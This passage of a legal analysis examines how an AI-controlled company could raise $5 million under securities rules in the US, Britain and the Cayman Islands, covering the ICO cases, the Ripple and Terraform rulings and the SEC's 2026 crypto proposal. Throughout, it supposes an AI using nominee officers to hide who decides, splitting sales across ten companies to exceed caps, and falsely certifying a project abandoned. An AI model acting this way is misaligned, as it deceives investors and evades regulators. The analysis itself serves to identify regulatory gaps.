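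Nobody knows how many Americans bought tokens despite the contractual ban. Kaplan called the ban "easily circumvented", and Block.one had kept no records of who bought. When investors later sued, the firm handling their proposed settlement had to look for buyers by advertising on sites such as Facebook and Reddit. The investors' lawyers assumed that about 36 percent of trading in the tokens was American, based on a consultancy's estimate of the share of all cryptocurrency traders who lived in the United States. The judge doubted that the estimate applied to this sale.

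The case shows that some Americans will get past a block on U.S. IP addresses and an unchecked declaration. It is poor evidence of how well proper identity checks work, because Block.one did not make any.

### Who can sue after Morrison

The investors also faced an obstacle in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), in which the Supreme Court limited the reach of American securities law. Investors can generally sue under that law only if they bought a security listed on an American exchange or bought another security in a "domestic transaction". Courts in New York treat a transaction as domestic if the parties became irrevocably bound, or ownership passed, in the United States.

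Those tests are hard to apply to tokens. One federal court had looked at where the buyer accepted the contract, and another at where most of the computers that confirm transactions were located. Kaplan preferred the location of the first computer to confirm the particular purchase, but he did not have to decide the question. He rejected a $27.5 million settlement because the lead investor had bought partly abroad and so might have accepted too little for investors who had bought entirely in the United States.

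A revised $22 million settlement in the Block.one case covered only purchases made in the United States, as Kitco (2023) reports. The court approved a later version in January 2025, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Many people who funded the company from other countries therefore got nothing from the case.

The SEC and federal prosecutors can bring fraud cases over some foreign sales that private investors cannot. After *Morrison*, Congress allowed these cases in the Dodd-Frank Act if significant steps in the fraud took place in the United States, or if foreign conduct had a foreseeable and substantial effect there. A federal appeals court applied this wider test in *SEC v. Scoville* (2019).

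If the Example company's AI wrote false statements on a server in Virginia, the SEC would have a good argument that a significant step took place there. The argument would be weaker if copies of the AI in several countries had each written part of the text. The SEC would also have to decide whether to spend its limited budget on a company whose victims were all foreign.

### Britain and the Cayman Islands

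Because Regulation S leaves so much out, most of the protection has to come from the buyers' own country. Britain replaced its rules on 19 January 2026. The *Public Offers and Admissions to Trading Regulations 2024* prohibit offers of securities to the public unless an exception applies. A company can rely on an exception if it does one of the following:

- raises no more than £5 million in Britain
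- sells only to qualified investors, who are mostly professionals and institutions
- offers the securities to fewer than 150 other people
- sells in units of at least £50,000

A company can also offer securities that will trade on a market such as the London Stock Exchange. According to Mondaq, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decides when the company needs a prospectus for such an offer. For larger sales of unlisted securities, the new regime provides for public offer platforms, which the FCA supervises and which are similar in role to American funding portals.

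None of these exceptions depends on who runs the company. A company formed in Britain needs a human director with a verified identity, but an American company does not become a British company by selling to British buyers.

A separate British law on financial promotions is a bigger obstacle. An FCA-authorised firm must normally approve an invitation to invest before the public sees it, unless the invitation goes only to exempt groups, such as people who certify that they are wealthy or experienced investors. The approving firm can be punished if the promotion is misleading, so it has a reason to ask who makes the company's decisions.

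LoPucki found that a Cayman Islands LLC does not need any humans. Cayman companies that do business abroad generally may not offer securities to the Cayman public, which protects local residents but not buyers elsewhere. Since 2020, a business that sells new tokens to the public from the islands has had to register with the local regulator, which considers whether the business's senior officers are fit for the job. A token issuer without officers would probably have trouble registering, but the requirement does not apply to ordinary shares.

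Companies do not necessarily use all this freedom. OffshoreAlert's *Chase Williams et al v. Block.one et al* reports that the Cayman register listed three human directors for Block.one. Banks, exchanges and business partners may expect directors even where the law does not require them. The EU takes a middle position on tokens by requiring the offeror to be a legal person.

In its August 2026 crypto proposal, the SEC acknowledges that some issuers may sell tokens offshore because existing American requirements fit them badly. It also acknowledges that Americans who buy those tokens offshore may have weaker protection.

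### Selling $5 million of notes in Britain

The Example company's shares would fall into Category 3, which has a one-year waiting period. But Category 1 includes an American company's ordinary debt if the company sells it in a single foreign country, under that country's law, and in a currency other than the dollar. Sterling loan notes sold only to British residents would have no waiting period and would carry no votes.

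A pound is worth more than a dollar, so a $5 million sale fits under the £5 million exception and needs no British prospectus or platform. At 8 percent interest, however, the notes would cost the company $400,000 a year, two-thirds of its profit, and it would eventually have to repay them.

The AI could do nearly all the work. It would put the offering documents behind a password, check each buyer's address, refuse Americans and keep the records that Block.one did not keep. The company's home state might still regulate an offer made from that state, because Regulation S does not override state law.

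A company with an informed officer can tell the buyers and the British firm that approves the promotion that an AI is in charge, and the officer can sign the notes. A nominee officer has less to do here than on any other American route, because there is no SEC form to sign and nobody checks the nominee's record. The British firm might expose the nominee by asking for a meeting.

A company with no human officer could complete the sale without breaking a federal signature rule, which it could not do even under Rule 506. It would still need the approving firm, which would probably insist on speaking to a person. If the AI contacted only wealthy investors who are exempt, the company would not need that firm, and the bank that received the money might be the only business to ask for a human.

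## Unregistered token sales from the 2017 boom to the Ripple case

To sell notes in Britain, the Example company would have to plan around the rules of two countries. Many issuers did no such planning during the token boom of 2017 and 2018. In sales called initial coin offerings, or ICOs, they published a "whitepaper" about a product they hoped to build, gave out a digital wallet address and accepted money from almost anyone. Courts decided afterward, in some cases years later, whether the issuers had sold securities.

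### The Howey test

Courts use a test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946) to decide whether a token's seller has offered an investment contract. In that case, a Florida business sold small strips of a citrus grove, along with contracts to manage the trees and share the profits. Most buyers did not want to farm. The Supreme Court held that the business had sold securities, even though each buyer owned a piece of land.

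Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) divides the test into four parts, and a sale has to satisfy all of them:

1. Buyers invest money, which can include cryptocurrency.
2. They invest in a common enterprise. Courts usually accept this if the seller pools the money, so that buyers gain or lose together.
3. They reasonably expect a profit.
4. The profit will come from the efforts of others.

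People who buy something to use it are not investing. In *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), the Supreme Court held that "shares" in a housing cooperative were not securities, because people bought them to get an apartment.

On the fourth part, lower courts look for managerial work that decides whether the business succeeds. Clerical and technical tasks do not count, even if the business could not run without them.

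### What the boom raised

*Initial Coin Offerings* (Howell, Niessner and Yermack, 2020) covers more than 1,500 ICOs that together raised $12.9 billion. The average ICO raised a little under $9 million, but a few very large sales pull that figure up, so the Example company's $5 million would have been an ordinary target.

Block.one's EOS sale lasted almost a year, but Brave, which makes a web browser, sold $35 million of tokens in about 30 seconds in May 2017. Buyers had a reason to hurry, because tokens opened on exchanges at an average of 179 percent above their sale price, typically within weeks, according to *Digital Tulips?* by the finance researchers Benedetti and Kostovetsky.

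"Digital Tulips? Returns to Investors in Initial Coin Offerings" estimated that fewer than half of issuers were still active four months after their sales ended. The estimate was based on whether a company still posted on Twitter, so some of the companies counted as inactive may only have stopped posting.

Estimates of fraud depend heavily on how fraud is defined. Satis Group, an advisory firm, classed about 78 percent of ICOs as scams in 2018, but those scams took only about 11 percent of the money raised. The *Wall Street Journal* reviewed 1,450 ICOs the same year and found warning signs in 271, such as copied documents, guaranteed returns, and missing or fake executives. The newspaper counted only visible signs, so it would have missed well-hidden frauds.

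Some ICOs listed team members who did not exist. Miroskii, an ICO that claimed to have raised more than $830,000, used a photograph of the actor Ryan Gosling for its graphic designer's profile. An AI inventing a team could now generate faces that match no real person.

Howell and colleagues found that issuers that disclosed more tended to survive and hire people more often. This may be because better businesses had more to disclose. The finding also does not show whether buyers paid more because a team gave its names. Many buyers had little reason to check, since tokens nearly tripled in price on average.

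### The DAO Report

In a July 2017 report on an organisation called The DAO, the SEC warned ICO issuers that the Howey test applied to them. Slock.it, a German company, had designed The DAO in 2016 as an investment fund that would run on smart contracts. Buyers paid ether worth about $150 million for tokens that let them vote on projects and share in any returns. Before the fund had backed any projects, a hacker exploited a flaw in the code and diverted about a third of the ether.

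The DAO had no directors or managers, and its promoters presented it as an organisation that ran on code. The SEC still found that investors relied on the managerial efforts of others. Slock.it's founders had built and promoted the fund and picked the "curators" who decided which proposals reached a vote. Token holders had little real control through their votes because they were scattered, mostly anonymous and dependent on the curators for information. The SEC concluded that The DAO had sold securities but did not bring charges.

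The SEC's DAO report would be harder to apply if an AI had done the curators' job. The SEC could still have cited Slock.it's promise of expertise to buyers. But if the founders had left before the sale and only the AI had chosen projects, no one the SEC credited with managing the venture would still have been doing so.

### How the SEC stopped Telegram

Telegram, the messaging company, tried harder to comply. In early 2018 it raised $1.7 billion from 171 wealthy or institutional buyers, using Rule 506(c) for Americans and Regulation S for everyone else. It promised to deliver tokens called Grams once it had built a blockchain. The buyers planned to sell many of their Grams to the public.

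The SEC sued Telegram in October 2019, shortly before the delivery date. In March 2020 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, blocked delivery of the Grams. He treated the first sale and the expected resales as a single scheme to distribute Grams to the public, so the exemptions Telegram claimed for the first sale did not apply. Telegram gave up the project, agreed to return more than $1.2 billion and paid an $18.5 million penalty.

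The SEC had time to act because Telegram's buyers paid well over a year before they were due to receive their tokens. If an AI delivered tokens within seconds of payment, the public would already have them by the time the SEC learned of the sale.

### Ripple's three kinds of sale

Ripple Labs, a payments company in San Francisco, had been selling a token called XRP for years when the SEC sued it in December 2020. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres split the case by how people had obtained their XRP. The table follows *Ripple opinion's two holdings encourage crypto fans, potentially curb enforcement* (Nelson, 2023).

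| How Ripple distributed XRP | Value | Investment contract? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sales to institutions under written contracts | $728 million | Yes | Ripple had told these buyers how its work would make XRP more valuable |
| Sales on exchanges | $757 million | No | Buyers could not know whether they were paying Ripple |
| Payments to employees and others | $609 million | No | Recipients paid no money for the tokens |

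Exchange software matches buyers and sellers who do not know each other's identities. Ripple's own sales made up less than 1 percent of worldwide XRP trading after 2017, according to Blockworks' *Judge rules in SEC case vs Ripple*, so almost everyone who bought XRP on an exchange bought it from someone other than Ripple. Torres reasoned that these buyers could not have relied on promises from Ripple in particular. She also noted that they generally had not seen the brochures that institutions received.

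The result is odd, because it gave the protection of registration to the investors best able to look after themselves but not to the general public. It would also suit an AI-controlled company well, since the company could create a token and have a trading program sell small amounts on exchanges every day without ever dealing with a buyer.

### A second judge disagrees

Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court rejected this approach 18 days later, in the SEC's case against Terraform Labs. Terraform's linked tokens had collapsed in May 2022, wiping out more than $40 billion. The company had argued that the Ripple ruling defeated the SEC's case.

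Rakoff refused to treat tokens differently based on how people had bought them. Terraform had told the public that it would use the proceeds to improve its blockchain and make the tokens more valuable. *Judge rejects Ripple approach, Terraform will face fraud charges* (Tonkovic, 2023) quotes him as saying that people who bought on exchanges "had every bit as good a reason" as institutions to believe this. The ruling came early in the case, when a judge assumes the SEC's allegations are true.

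Rakoff's reasoning fits the Howey test better than Torres's. The test depends on what buyers expect, and someone who buys a token from a stranger can still expect the issuer's work to raise the token's price, as people do when they buy second-hand shares. Torres's approach makes more sense if the issuer says little in public. Mayer Brown's *Ripple Is Not a Tidal Wave* (2023) points out that neither ruling binds other courts.

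### The penalty and the end of the appeals

In August 2024 Judge Torres fined Ripple $125,035,150 for the institutional sales and ordered it not to break the registration rules again (Torres, 2024). The SEC had asked for almost $2 billion. The judge refused to make Ripple hand over its profits because the SEC had not proved that investors lost money, according to Fenwick's *SEC v. Ripple Decision Makes Waves in Digital Assets Enforcement*. She also declined to waive the bad actor disqualification.

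Both sides appealed, then agreed to settle if Torres would cancel the order and cut the penalty to $50 million. She refused, as PYMNTS's *Ripple and SEC End Legal Battle by Dropping Appeals* reports. On 7 August 2025 both sides dropped their appeals, leaving the penalty and the order in place, according to the SEC's *Ripple Labs, Inc., Bradley Garlinghouse, and Christian A. Larsen* (2025). The SEC waived the disqualification the next day. Because the appeals were dropped, no appeals court has decided whether Torres or Rakoff was right.

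The penalty was about 17 percent of what Ripple raised from institutions, a far larger share than Block.one paid over EOS. But Ripple had the money for years before the penalty, and Torres ruled that it did not have to register the tokens it sold on exchanges.

### The March 2026 interpretation

The SEC set out its reading of the test in *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), a joint document with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC, which regulates futures markets, said it would follow the same reading. Before this, the analysis often depended on whether a network was sufficiently "decentralized", meaning that no core team still drove its value. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the focus has shifted towards what the issuer has said and done.

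Under the interpretation, most tokens are not securities in themselves. A token becomes subject to an investment contract when the issuer persuades people to buy it by promising "essential managerial efforts" from which they could reasonably expect a profit. The SEC considers several things about the promise:

- **Who made it.** Promises by unconnected fans do not count unless the issuer authorised them or colluded in them.
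- **When.** The promise must reach buyers before or during the sale. A later promise does not turn an earlier sale into a securities sale.
- **Where.** A contract, a whitepaper, a private message, the issuer's website and its official social media accounts all count.
- **How specific it was.** A business plan with milestones, a timeline, staff and funding probably creates an expectation of profit. A vague statement with no workable plan probably does not.

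The SEC is closer to Rakoff on whether an issuer's promises can reach people who buy on an exchange. Those buyers can read promises on the issuer's website, just as institutional buyers can.

Under the interpretation, securities law stops applying to trades in a token once the issuer has done the promised work and said so publicly. It also stops applying if the issuer publicly abandons the project, or does nothing for so long that nobody could still expect it to deliver. The issuer remains liable for its original sale if it sold without registration or an exemption, and for fraud if it lied.

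Venable notes that the interpretation does not necessarily bind courts or settle how state securities laws apply. A company that relied on it could still lose a case brought by a private investor or a state regulator.

### Does an AI's work count as the efforts of others?

No court appears to have decided whether an AI's future decisions are "the efforts of others" when a token's value depends on them.

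The argument for counting an AI's work as the "efforts of others" under the Howey test starts from the test's purpose, which is to protect investors who hand over money and depend on somebody else's management. They depend on an AI manager just as much as a human one. An AI that chooses products, sets prices and hires contractors is doing managerial work, unlike software that automatically confirms payments. The Supreme Court wanted a flexible test so that sellers could not escape the law by inventing new arrangements. If an AI's work did not count, any promoter could avoid registration by letting a model make the decisions.

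The contrary argument relies on the wording. In *Howey* the Court referred to profits from the efforts of "the promoter or a third party", which most naturally means a person. The SEC and CFTC call a system decentralized if it operates autonomously and no "person, entity, or group" controls it. Read literally, that definition would include a blockchain network managed by an AI, as long as nobody controls the AI. A lawyer for the seller could add that software is a product whose buyers rely on how well it works, much as the owner of a machine does.

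A developer might also argue that all the human effort came before the sale. In *SEC v. Life Partners* (1996), a federal appeals court held that shares in the life insurance policies of terminally ill people were not securities, because the seller's skilled work was in choosing the policies and it did little except paperwork after the sale. Another appeals court reached the opposite result for a similar business in *SEC v. Mutual Benefits Corp.* (2005). A developer who trained an AI, released it and then stopped working on it would prefer the first decision. But the AI's later decisions might determine whether the business succeeds, unlike the paperwork in *Life Partners*.

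For a company like the Example company, the first argument should easily succeed. The company is a legal person that owns or rents the AI, and the AI's work for the business is the company's own effort. A promise on the company's website that its AI will double sales is the company's promise, whether a human or the AI wrote it.

The wording matters more when an AI issues a token from its own wallet, without a company. The AI could publish a detailed business plan, and buyers might well believe it, but the SEC looks for promises by an issuer, which an AI cannot be. If a court found no human to treat as the promoter, it would have to either interpret "issuer" more broadly or leave the sale unregulated. Congress could resolve this by stating that the efforts of an automated system count, whoever controls it.

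### Tokens that nobody makes promises about

An AI could avoid this argument by promising buyers nothing. The clearest example is a meme coin, a token based on a joke or trend that people buy for amusement or in the hope that others will want it. The SEC does not regard ordinary meme coins as securities, because their price depends on supply and demand rather than anyone's management.

An AI has already helped make a memecoin valuable. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, connected to a social media account. In October 2024 an anonymous user created a coin called GOAT, based on one of the bot's running jokes, and the bot began to promote it. The following month GOAT's total market value exceeded $1 billion. Under the 2026 interpretation, the bot's posts would be treated as those of an unconnected fan unless the coin's creator had arranged them.

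That figure was the coins' market value, not money the bot had raised. Admirers had sent the bot some coins. An AI that issued its own coin and kept a large share could gradually sell that share and spend the proceeds on computing.

Somebody who buys such a coin gets no registration statement and generally isn't protected by securities fraud rules either, because the sale involves no security. Cahill's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2026) explains that the CFTC can still pursue fraud and manipulation in some of these sales. Ordinary criminal fraud law also applies, but if an AI says almost nothing, prosecutors have few statements they can call false.

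The interpretation's main weakness is that a seller who gives buyers a detailed plan has to register or find an exemption, while a seller who tells them nothing useful does not. The SEC can reply that people who buy with no promise are gambling and that Congress did not ask it to regulate gambling. That reply is reasonable for a joke coin, but less so if buyers know that a capable AI is behind the coin and expect the AI to do something profitable.

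### What the Example company may sell

The table applies the interpretation to four tokens that the company might issue.

| Token | What the company tells buyers | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Voucher for a year of bookkeeping | How to use it | Not a security |
| Meme coin with a cartoon robot | Nothing about future work or profit | Not a security |
| The same coin | The AI will buy computing capacity, double its customers by 2028 and use the profits to buy back coins | Subject to an investment contract |
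| Token that pays a share of profits | Anything | A security |

The voucher is the safest choice. At $500 each, the company would have to sell 10,000 to raise $5 million, and it would then owe 10,000 customers a year of service. These advance payments would give it less freedom than money from shareholders.

The meme coin creates no such debt, but the AI would have to be very disciplined about what it says. A private message counts as a promise to the person who receives it, so one enthusiastic reply about future profits could turn that buyer's purchase into an investment contract. The AI could try to avoid this by selling every coin in a day and announcing its business plan a week later. The announcement would not change the legal status of the earlier sales, but a court might treat the whole sequence as a single scheme, as Castel did with Telegram.

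To sell the third or fourth token, the company would need to register or use an exemption. The exemptions the SEC proposed in August 2026 could eventually cover the third token.

An informed officer could approve what the AI tells buyers and stop it from making promises. A nominee officer would make almost no difference, because selling the voucher or the meme coin requires no SEC form or signature. For the same reason, a company with no human officer could sell either one without breaking a federal securities rule. It might not need the bank that could have stopped its sale of notes in Britain, since an AI can keep cryptocurrency in a digital wallet and pay some computing providers with it.

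## The SEC's 2026 proposal for crypto offerings

If the Example company sells its robot coin with a promise to use future profits to buy back coins, it has to register the sale or find an exemption. On 18 August 2026 the SEC proposed two new exemptions for such sales under the name Regulation Crypto Assets. The smaller one would let a company raise up to $5 million, the amount the Example company wants, with fewer checks than crowdfunding or Regulation A.

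### The status of the proposal

The SEC approved the proposal without a public meeting after cancelling one it had announced the week before, according to TheCorporateCounsel.net's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026). Chairman Paul Atkins and Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda all issued statements in support. The comment period ended on 20 October, but the SEC's comment file lists two meetings in early November between SEC staff and Andreas Park, a finance professor at the University of Toronto.

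The SEC had not adopted the rules by early December, so no company could use them yet. On 3 December Atkins told an SEC committee that regulating finance on blockchains was his top priority, as The Block's *SEC Chair Atkins signals broader tokenized securities rulemaking in coming months* (2026) reports. The rules he had in mind would build on a separate September exemption, which lets platforms trade tokenized shares of public companies. That exemption doesn't help the Example company, because the company is private.

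### The CLARITY Act

Congress has been working on a broader law, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC. The House passed it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. As introduced in the House, the bill would exempt token sales from registration if the issuer intended its blockchain to become "mature", generally within four years.

The bill stalled in the Senate on 15 September 2026, when 49 senators voted to take it up and 50 voted against. It needed 60 votes, according to WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Banks and crypto companies had fought over rewards for holding stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency. According to The Block's *Democrats Horsford and Gottheimer see a path to reviving the Clarity Act* (2026), the final obstacle was President Trump's crypto wealth, because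 many Democrats wanted stricter ethics rules.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Two House Democrats hope to pass a new version of the CLARITY Act in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026). Republican senator Bernie Moreno answered "Zero. Zero." when asked what Congress could achieve before then.

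Without the Act, the SEC must rely on its existing powers. In The Block's *Hill, Moreno blame delays for missed Clarity Act window* (2026), Moreno estimates that regulators could achieve 80 percent of what the Act would do. French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, objects that opponents can challenge agency rules in court and that the rules would not be permanent. This matters a lot to a start-up that plans to build a network over ten years, but an AI that wanted to raise $5 million once and spend it on computing power would need the exemption to last only a few weeks.

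### A $5 million sale with no reviewer

Both exemptions would apply only to what the SEC calls a "covered investment contract". Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the contract must involve a token that is not itself a security and may not include any other asset. The robot coin would qualify. A token that pays a share of profits would not, because it is a security. A package of coins and shares would also fail to qualify, because the shares are another asset.

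The smaller exemption is called the startup exemption, although an issuer of any age could use it. The issuer would file a short notice with the SEC and publish its disclosure on a free website, and it could begin selling the same day. It would not need financial statements or SEC approval, and the proposal sets no conditions on who may buy, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. Pryor Cashman's *SEC Proposes Crypto Offering Exemptions* notes that the issuer could also advertise and that buyers could resell their tokens without waiting.

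The nurse who may invest only $4,000 a year through crowdfunding could put all $30,000 of her savings into a sale under the startup exemption.

The SEC justifies the light requirements by pointing to the $5 million limit and the exemption's four-year duration. This is not very convincing, because a crowdfunding company that raises $5 million needs an auditor and a portal, and its ordinary investors are limited in how much they can each invest. The SEC's better argument is about network effects. A payment token becomes more useful as more people hold it, so limits on buyers can damage the product. But the Example company's bookkeeping software works equally well however many people own the coin, and the proposed definition does not exclude such a company.

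The $5 million limit is a total for all four years, according to Steptoe's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets*. Tokens that the issuer gives people in return for work also count toward it. If the Example company paid its contractors $200,000 in tokens, it could sell only $4.8 million worth to investors.

A private company with many shareholders may have to register its shares and start reporting to the SEC. The SEC does not regard covered investment contracts as equity, so the Example company could have 50,000 coin holders without triggering that duty.

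### Who could be the issuer

Rule 200(b)(2) would let the issuer be "an entity, an individual, or a group of individuals or entities". The SEC wants to accommodate developers who have not yet hired a lawyer or could not yet afford to form a company. It cites an earlier letter in which Vanguard Global Holdings wrote that many blockchain projects begin in garages and at kitchen tables.

An AI could not be the issuer in its own name, because the SEC uses "individual" to mean a natural person: it describes a possible entities-only rule as "excluding natural persons". But an LLC that an AI controls is an entity, so it could be the issuer. The company would not have to be American, so a Cayman Islands LLC with no humans could use the startup exemption even though it cannot use crowdfunding.

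The rule is much stricter for groups. Every member, or someone authorised to act for that member, would have to sign the notice and make its certifications, and the members would be responsible individually and jointly. A group can exist without a formal agreement if its members act together.

Suppose three developers release an AI that sells coins from a digital wallet, without forming a company. If they are acting together, all three must sign a joint notice. If one stays anonymous, the group has not met this requirement, and the other two could also lose the exemption. The proposal would excuse a failure to comply only if it was insignificant to the offering, did not concern a protection meant for the particular buyer, and followed a reasonable, good-faith attempt to comply. Deliberately hiding a member would not count as such an attempt.

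A company avoids this problem because one authorised person could sign for it. Rule 200 does not require that person to be an officer, so an AI-controlled company might hire an outside lawyer to sign, as it could for Form D.

### Form NOR and the disclosure on the website

The notice is called Form NOR, for "notice of reliance". The issuer would give names, a jurisdiction, a telephone number, an email address and a street address if it has one. According to Steptoe, the issuer would also certify that it intends to finish its promised work within four years. The Example company could not honestly certify this about a promise to buy back coins forever. It would have to promise something it could finish, such as buying back $1 million worth by a certain date.

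Issuers file Form NOR through EDGAR, so somebody must first open an account with a notarised signature. Unlike an issuer relying on Rule 506, an issuer using Form NOR must file before any sale, and it has no exemption if it doesn't. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, notes that anything the issuer tells potential buyers before it files may count as an offer that the exemption does not protect.

Under Rule 103, the issuer would publish information on its website, including the promised work and progress on it, the use of the money, the token's supply, the risks, and who has permission to change the software. The issuer would also have to describe "the material aspects of the issuer's management", any conflicts of interest, and people connected with the issuer, such as founders, employees and contractors.

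For an AI-controlled company, this is an improvement on Form D and Form C, which require the names of "persons" who act as officers. The word "management" isn't limited to persons. If an AI sets prices and approves spending, the company probably could not describe its management truthfully without mentioning the AI. The company would also find it harder to leave out its founder, because Rule 103 has no time limit for founders, while Form D covers only promoters from the past five years.

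However, Rule 103 has an important weakness, because it lets an issuer omit information that is "unknown or not reasonably available". That is sensible for a project that uses open-source code by anonymous programmers. But an AI could have an anonymous person form its company and then truthfully write that it does not know who the founder was. The company should not be able to use the same exception when a nominee does not know who makes its decisions, because the issuer is the company, and its own records would show who does.

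Buyers might also learn of changes late. The issuer would have to correct the notice as soon as practicable after a material change in its information, but would have to update the website only once a year, within 30 days after the calendar year ends. If an informed officer resigned in January 2029 and a nominee took over, the company might not have to update its description of management until the end of January 2030. Selling more coins in the meantime without mentioning the change could still be fraud.

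### Ten companies and ten coins

The SEC wants to stop issuers from using the startup exemption repeatedly. After the exemption's four years, neither the issuer nor its affiliates could use it again for the same token or a "substantially similar" one. Affiliates include companies under common control. As an example of similar tokens, the SEC describes two that have different names but work in exactly the same way.

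An AI could get around this by building something different each time. It might run ten companies with different products, such as an invoicing tool, a payroll tool and a tax calculator, and sell a separate coin for each. At $5 million per company, it would raise $50 million. The crowdfunding rules would add together all ten companies' sales. The proposed startup limit does not mention affiliates' sales, although the limit in the larger exemption does.

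The SEC worries that its restriction might be too hard on serial entrepreneurs. A human founder usually needs months to build a new product, which limits how often they can raise money, but an AI might need only a few days. The SEC could limit such repeated fundraising by applying the $5 million limit to all companies under common control, whatever they sell.

The proposed bad-actor rule would cover the same persons as Regulation A's, but a conviction or order from before the new rule took effect would not disqualify a company. The company would only have to disclose it to buyers. If the rule took effect in July 2027, Alder, which the SEC sanctioned on 1 June in the earlier example, could use the startup exemption a month after that order.

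### How a token could leave securities law

Under the SEC's March 2026 interpretation, a token stops being subject to an investment contract once the issuer finishes or abandons the promised work. The proposal would add a safe harbor that lets an issuer establish this by certifying on a transition report, Form TR, that it has completed or permanently stopped its promised managerial work (Croke Fairchild, *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"*, 2026).

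Every issuer that used the startup exemption would have to file Form TR within four years, whether or not it had finished the work. An issuer that hadn't finished would report that on the form and would need another exemption to continue selling.

Issuers would have considerable influence over when their work counts as finished. If an issuer promised to make its network decentralized, the SEC would judge the result by the issuer's own description of decentralization. An AI could promise very little, such as renting one server and adding 100 customers, and finish within a month. Careful buyers would pay less for a coin with such a modest promise, but the exemption would also allow sales to people who hadn't looked at the promise closely.

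The option to stop permanently is harder to apply to an AI. When a human team gives up, its members take other jobs and people notice. An AI could certify that the Example company had permanently stopped work, then continue the same project through another company a few days later, and outsiders might never connect the two. The proposal would let the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance reject some transition reports, but the company could have spent the money by then.

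An issuer that never meant to do the work would still have lied when it certified on Form NOR that it intended to. Proving this would require evidence of what the company intended four years earlier, and the best evidence might be the instructions or records of an AI that had since been replaced.

### The fundraising exemption

The larger exemption resembles Regulation A. The table compares it with the startup exemption.

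| | Startup exemption | Fundraising exemption, Tier 1 | Fundraising exemption, Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | $5 million in total over four years | $20 million in 12 months | $75 million in 12 months |
| Issuer | Entity, individual or group | US entity only | US entity only |
| SEC approval before sale | No | Yes | Yes |
| Financial statements | None | Required | Required, with an audit |
| Limit per purchase for non-accredited individuals | None | 10 percent of income or net worth, whichever is larger | Same as Tier 1 |

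An issuer raising funds would have to be formed in the United States, have more than half its assets there, and run its business mainly from there. Most of its executive officers or directors would have to be US citizens or residents. These conditions are written for a company with human managers who live somewhere. The asset test would also be hard to apply to a company that rents its servers and keeps its money in cryptocurrency, because a digital wallet has no obvious location.

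The issuer, its principal executive, financial and accounting officers, and a majority of its board "or other governing body" would sign the offering statement. As under Regulation A, the company could not sell until the SEC qualified the offering.

The exemption also requires sales to be at a fixed price, so a trading program could not use it to sell a few coins on an exchange each day at the market price, as Ripple did with XRP. The startup exemption has no such requirement.

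Both exemptions would override state registration requirements. American CryptoFed, which a Wyoming court barred from issuing its Locke tokens without state registration, could avoid that requirement if its tokens qualified. The change would also remove a check on the Example company, because only the SEC's staff would review a Tier 1 offering under the proposal, while state regulators also review one under Regulation A.

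### Questions the SEC has asked

The SEC asked the public whether to change the startup exemption, and some possible changes would greatly affect AI-controlled companies.

In Question 49, the SEC asks whether it should exclude natural persons and allow only entities. This could make matters worse, because a human who sells coins in his own name is personally responsible for what he certifies, while an LLC with no members or officers is the form an AI would choose. If the SEC allows only entities, it should also require each one to name a human who accepts responsibility.

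In Question 50, the SEC asks whether to add the fundraising exemption's American conditions, including the one about officers and directors, or to require only a principal place of business in the United States. Requiring American officers or directors would exclude a company that has neither. Requiring only a place of business would be weaker, since an AI-controlled company could rent an office in the United States.

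Questions 60 and 61 concern unincorporated organizations and addresses. Requiring a street address would help someone serve a lawsuit on the issuer but would reveal little about who runs it. The small house in Cheyenne that served as the address of 2,000 companies would satisfy such a rule. Unincorporated organizations are harder to deal with because their members may not know one another. If the SEC required every member to sign, as it would for a group, a large DAO could hardly use the exemption. If it let one representative sign for everyone, an AI could recruit that representative as easily as it recruits a nominee director.

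### Support and opposition

Some of the arguments in favour appear in letters that the SEC received before it wrote the proposal. The venture capital firm a16z supported a cap on sales because, without one, insiders could use the exemption to cash out instead of paying for development. It suggested a three-year period, as Peirce had in an earlier plan. Injective Labs, a blockchain company, wanted four years, and the SEC chose four to give issuers time to finish.

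The comment file on the proposal includes letters from the Blockchain Association, the DeFi Education Fund and Uniswap Labs, all of which represent or build crypto projects. Better Markets and the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, which campaign for stricter financial regulation, also wrote. The founder of Wefunder, a crowdfunding portal, submitted a letter too. Wefunder has a commercial interest in the outcome because the startup exemption would let issuers raise $5 million without paying a portal.

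Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith sent a joint letter. Warren is sceptical of crypto and will probably chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, according to MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026). The committee oversees the SEC, so her objections could have more influence than they did when the SEC made the proposal.

Opponents of the CLARITY Act argued that it was too lenient and had too few safeguards. That criticism applies especially to the startup exemption, because the SEC is relying on issuers to describe themselves honestly and nobody would check their descriptions before the public paid. Supporters can reply that many such issuers already sell tokens offshore or with no disclosure at all, so a short public notice would be an improvement. That is a reasonable argument for ordinary developers, who would gain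 an easy way to obey the law, but an AI-controlled company could use the same notice to appear compliant while misleading investors.

### The three variants under each exemption

Under the startup exemption, the company with an informed officer could comply fully. The officer would open the EDGAR account, sign Form NOR and state on the website that an AI makes the decisions. The officer would need to be careful when certifying that the company intends to finish the project within four years, because the AI chooses the company's plans. An officer who could stop the AI from abandoning the project would have a better basis for signing.

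No signature requirement or condition would reliably stop the company with a nominee officer. The nominee could sign everything, and the company would not face an auditor, a portal or an SEC reviewer who might ask questions. A description of management that left out the AI would probably be misleading, but somebody would have to discover the omission after the sale.

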